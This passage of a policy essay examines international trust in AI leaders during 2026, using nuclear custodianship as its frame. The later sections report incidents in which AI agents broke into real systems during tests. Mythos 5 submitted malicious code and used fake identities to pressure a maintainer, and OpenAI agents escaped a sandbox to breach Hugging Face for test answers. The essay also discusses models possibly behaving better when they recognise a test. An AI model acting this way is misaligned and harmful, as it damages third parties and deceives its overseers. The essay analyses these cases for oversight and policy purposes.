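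The trailing team can overtake the leader by cutting corners, so the leader must limit its own caution to a level that leaves its rival unwilling to do so. When both teams know how far apart they are, the winner's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, equals the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of one. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that chance is 0.4. Doubling the lead raises it to 0.8, while doubling the enmity instead lowers it to 0.2.

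This gives some support to chip controls, because a larger lead gives the leader more room for caution. But controls may also increase enmity. If a rule doubled both the American lead and the enmity between the two sides, the model would predict no gain in safety. The model also assumes that the leader will use its lead to be more cautious, which a government determined to maximise the lead may not do. Real companies and governments are far more complicated, so the model cannot settle the dispute, though it does show that being ahead is not enough to justify racing.

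The claim that the rival is less careful also needs evidence. Reuters reported that China has imposed rules on algorithms and training data and requires companies to label AI-generated content, while Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations. A neutral government comparing only their laws might not consider the United States the safer leader. But labels do little to control a powerful system, so China's rules do not prove that it takes greater care with the most dangerous systems.

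Even if a careful state wins the race, a less careful rival may still build something dangerous a few months later. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). A state could also accept independent testing and report its accidents while racing. The argument for staying ahead of China is weakest when used to justify refusing those checks, especially if China would have to accept them too.

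### Company leaders ask to slow down

By September 2026 some leaders of AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

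Five days later both men addressed the Security Council. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system for states to evaluate the most capable models. He told the Council that "no company and no nation can manage this alone".

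Would-be custodians rarely make such an admission, which contradicts the idea that a few responsible holders are enough. The head of an American company made it at the same meeting where an American official said there should be no pause, so a government that wanted to question Washington's judgement could quote American industry.

Critics may doubt how much the companies would give up. Asking for international rules commits a company to little while the government most able to impose them refuses, and the company can keep racing in the meantime. The companies can reasonably answer that one that slowed down alone would lose the lead to a competitor, and that a joint slowdown invites lawsuits like the one in September. Governments can make the same argument, so the companies' appeals for international agreement are more useful than promises of individual restraint.

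### Does anyone call the leaders unfit?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, as the Assembly's president noted in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). If governments had begun to reject the AI leaders as custodians, some would probably have said so there, but the best-reported speeches in that debate and in the Security Council focused on other issues.

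| State | Whom its speakers criticised or wanted to check | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A handful of technology companies | Regulation of the companies and of AI |
| France | Private developers | Independent audits and common rules within the UN |
| Britain | AI companies | Safety, transparency and better protection against accidents |
| South Korea | Nobody in particular | Preparation for unequal benefits |
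| Russia | Nobody in particular | Human control, under rules that each state sets for itself |

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil used the harshest language, accusing the companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN. He did not direct the charge at the American government, though it would fit, since that government had voted against the UN's panel. Brazil has objected to a monopoly of nuclear responsibility since the 1960s, so it would be a likely candidate to extend the argument to AI.

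Governments do talk about responsibility in relation to AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security in December 2025 that acknowledged risks from the irresponsible use of AI. They were referring to what people might do with the technology, and did not call any state irresponsible.

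The clearest attack on a state's fitness came from the United States, itself one of the leaders in AI. In Paris, Vance warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which he said would try to seize their information infrastructure. He did not name China, but most listeners must have understood the reference. His warning belongs to the second level of refusal, the denial of one state's role. It also fits the alliance explanation, because the United States is China's rival and stood to gain the customers who turned away from it.

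Very few states have publicly argued that racing makes the United States or China unfit to lead in AI, and no speaker made the argument in full in the prominent speeches of 2025 and 2026. A delegation whose speech drew little attention may have done so, but being sure would require reading all 128 statements.

Several things could explain the silence. The leaders have broken no treaty, and many governments want more access to their chips and models, so they have reason to be polite. Criticizing companies is also safer than criticizing Washington or Beijing, since a government can demand that OpenAI be more open without risking its security guarantee or its trade with China. The silence does not prove that governments trust the leaders, just as disarmament supporters' silence in meetings with nuclear-armed governments did not prove trust.

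### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has tried to turn general worry about AI into specific duties. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact".

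The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

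The third guardrail would reverse the NPT's inspection arrangement, because experts would check the developers that have the technology rather than the countries that do without it. Britain has also offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. That expertise could help states without their own laboratories judge what the companies tell them.

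Burnham pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks, but he did not accuse the United States or China of irresponsibility. His guardrails mostly describe what developers should do. If governments adopted them, the states that host those developers would carry most of the burden, so the compact could become a first set of special responsibilities for AI. Asking the leading states to accept such duties would still recognise their leadership.

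Britain's own record complicates the appeal. It refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, under a different prime minister. It also plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The larger obstacle is that the G20 normally works by consensus and the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Burnham may have to choose between keeping independent checks in the compact and getting the United States to sign it.

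## AI safety failures and release decisions in 2026

Britain wants other countries to draw on the expertise of its AI Security Institute (AISI), but in July 2026 an AI model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's own tests. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. If careless handling of AI can make other countries trust a state less, governments' reactions to these incidents may show early signs of it.

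### The British test

UK AISI studies how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can attack computer networks. It gives an agent a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In July it ran one such evaluation 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

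In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and the outcome depended on people being alert.

AISI deliberately chose permissive conditions to measure the most that the models could do. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour. Members of the public cannot use the models this way. The institute also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI thinks this may have encouraged the misconduct but does not fully explain it, because an agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had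 the instructions it needed.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no dedicated real-time monitoring for these tests. The misconduct began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when a general security alert flagged unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI then notified the affected parties and published its account on 4 August.

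William Walker's standard for nuclear custodians includes an exceptional duty of care. AISI fell short of a similar duty before the incident but behaved well afterwards. It reported its own failure within a week, as AI developers would be asked to do under Britain's proposed Manchester Compact. But a government that relied on AISI to check others' precautions could reasonably ask who had been checking AISI's own.

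Few people seem to have asked this in public. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the summer's disclosures had "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about liability, but no government seems to have said that Britain was unfit to run such tests. Anthropic kept working with the institute on the investigation. The reaction to Britain therefore hardly amounted to censure, the mildest of the three levels of refusal.

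### What the institute and Anthropic concluded in October

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident. Both focused on alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits set for it.

During the test, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was attacking were simulated. In the AISI study *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this error explained the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone, and separately asked it about the situation.

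With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every trial. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its plan.

Other models had a milder form of the problem. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The six included models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the problem was not limited to one careless company.

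Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the company and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could be better trained, or they could be recognising that they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think such recognition may partly explain the good result for Opus 5.5, the only one of the seven models that did not attack. If they are right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model will behave well outside it.

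Anyone who wants to be trusted with advanced AI has to understand the systems in their care. In its June safety report, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour in tests to be roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. After investigating break-ins during its own tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Even if the company reported its June results honestly, a government that relied on them would have been misled.

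### The agents that broke into other systems

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to get the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from research use. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

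The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

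Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued their task recklessly. It still found no sign that they had goals of their own or had tried to evade oversight. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but for about a month outsiders had only its own account, which was too favourable to its models.

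Independent reviews help with this problem, but so far the companies under review have set the terms. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis of that week runs to 91 pages, but OpenAI wrote the account of what came before and after. Anthropic gave METR much broader access for an initial eight weeks, including permission for employees to share confidential information. A company that can choose its reviewer and limit the review's scope has more control over the result than a state has under international nuclear inspections.

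### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The rules cover risks including loss of control and "cyber offense" (Fortune, 2026), so the summer's incidents were an obvious early test.

In late August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation. By mid-October the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins and found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*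 (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson, however, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

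The companies may have a legal defence because the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might still have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act will be weakest when developers test their most capable and least understood models.

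A formal investigation would be serious for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not deny anyone's role as a custodian. The European Commission would be asking whether the two companies had followed rules that bind every large developer selling in the EU, including European ones. Even if it fined a company, it would be assuming that the company would stay in business and should do better. This would be closest to censuring a company for an act. The Commission has not publicly blamed the United States for failing to supervise either company.

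### Who received Mythos first

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks more like deliberate custody. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described a "striking leap" in test scores over earlier models. Citing the model's ability to hack, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

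In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. There were still two classes of user, because a sibling model, Mythos 5, went only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 is available by invitation only and lacks the filters built into Fable 5.

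The danger seems to have been real, not just a sales pitch. According to OpenAI, the models that broke into Hugging Face three months later exploited previously unknown software flaws. They came from a different company, but they showed that advanced models could do this to real systems. Holding back such a model gives defenders time. If a partner repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries without access to the model. Anthropic also gave up sales by waiting, which makes its restraint more believable than a promise would be.

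But Anthropic decided who would get that time. A hospital would have gained little if none of the chosen organisations maintained its software. Despite the restriction, a small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, but others might have.

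The EU had to consider how to deal with a model it did not control. The Commission was asked whether it had enough technical capacity to enforce its rules, according to Agence Europe. Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, pointed out that the Commission would be able to demand access to models where necessary from August. Until then, ENISA's access depended on an American company's goodwill. Virkkunen was claiming a legal right to inspect models, which would still leave Anthropic in control of its own.

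Hugging Face's staff tried Anthropic's Opus before turning to a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents in July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for cybersecurity only after the attack, so the company had to defend itself without OpenAI's best defensive tools.

In a statement that OpenAI published, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company hosts openly available models and would benefit commercially from this policy, but his objection goes further than the Commission's, because he rejects the idea that a few companies should keep the technology on everyone else's behalf. This resembles a rejection of the custodian role itself, though he wants every defender to have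 the tools, whereas the nuclear ban treaty's members want nobody to have the weapons. He was speaking for a company, so his view is not evidence of whether any state has withdrawn recognition.

Anthropic's decision in April to limit who could buy its model was sensible and probably gained some useful time. But it is a weak basis for lasting trust, because outsiders had no part in choosing the recipients and no way to appeal. The limits also dealt mainly with misuse by customers and did nothing about the risk from testing. Claude models had been entering strangers' systems during tests since January, and Anthropic did not find out until July.

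### When a state answers for its companies

A nuclear-weapon state owns its warheads and commands the people who handle them, so other governments know whom to blame. Companies run most AI tests and decide on most releases, but a state would be the one claiming to be a responsible custodian. A government that wanted to hold OpenAI's conduct against the United States would need to explain why the United States is responsible for it.

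In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules of international law on when conduct counts as a state's own. Courts and governments often rely on them, although they are not a treaty.

| Whose conduct it was | Does the state answer for it? | How this applies to the events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government body's | Yes, even if the body exceeded its authority | Britain answers for how AISI ran its test |
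| A company's, on the state's instructions or under its control | Yes | Neither company's account suggests that Washington directed the tests |
| A company's, which the state later adopted as its own | Yes | The United States has not done this |
| A company's, acting independently | Not for the act itself, but perhaps for failing to prevent it | The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins |

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its conduct is Britain's. The test would be unlawful only if Britain had also broken an obligation to another country, and nobody has shown that it did. Politically, though, Britain cannot easily distance itself from the test. The clearest case of a state answering for an AI failure therefore involves Britain, which presents itself as an inspector and broker, and not the United States or China.

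When a company acts independently, its government's responsibility depends largely on what the government knew and did. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though they did not find that it had laid them. Governments disagree about how far such a duty extends to computer networks, and the Albanian case involved deaths and a known danger. Still, it suggests how a government's responsibility could grow as it learns of a risk. Before July 2026 the US government could say that it had no reason to expect a laboratory's test to break into another company, but this would be harder to say if it happened again.

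States could also agree on a stricter rule. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments internationally responsible for their countries' activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and supervise. No similar treaty exists for advanced AI, but one would make the United States answerable for OpenAI's tests without proof that officials knew about them.

Governments can judge another state without waiting for a legal finding. Pakistan denied authorising A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology, but the sales still damaged its reputation as a custodian. If American or Chinese AI laboratories repeatedly caused harm abroad, other states could similarly conclude that a government unable to control its laboratories should not be trusted to lead in AI.

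Disclosure, inspection and sanctions each change what a host government can plausibly say about an AI company's safety failures. Once a company discloses an incident, its government can no longer claim it did not know. Inspection lets the government show that it is supervising the company, but the government also shares the blame if its inspectors miss a serious problem. By punishing the company, the government can distance itself from the conduct and show that it does not tolerate such behavior.

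A European fine on OpenAI would show that the EU supervises companies in its market, but not that the United States does, and it might draw attention to the lack of an American penalty. An American investigation would do more to support the United States' claim to be a responsible leader, even if it led to a smaller fine.

### What would show that a denial had occurred

The timing of the European inquiries is an important reason not to treat them as evidence of changed recognition. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, two years before the break-ins, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on a schedule the EU had already set. The incidents probably influenced whom the Commission questioned first and what it asked, but they cannot explain why it had the power to ask.

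To deny the United States the role of custodian, the EU would have to conclude that American supervision was inadequate and treat American models differently as a result. It might, for example, keep them out of public services while admitting equally capable models from countries with stricter oversight. The EU has done something similar with personal data. In 2015 and 2020, its highest court struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States because it found that American law did not protect the data well enough from surveillance. The court was judging the state's safeguards, regardless of individual companies' records. The AI Act has no comparable procedure for deciding whether another country supervises its AI laboratories properly.

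Britain's position would be in question if governments that had planned to rely on AISI's evaluations cited the July test and turned to another institute. A single cancelled project would be weak evidence, since governments also end cooperation because of budgets or rivalries. A government that left because of the test should also be willing to return once independent reviewers confirmed that the institute's new controls worked.

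Critics who rejected the role of custodian itself would support a rule that no state or company may build or test systems of this kind, however careful it is. Calls to slow down do not go that far. Anthropic has cited the break-ins as a reason to support a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", but under such an agreement the same companies would still build the systems, just more slowly.
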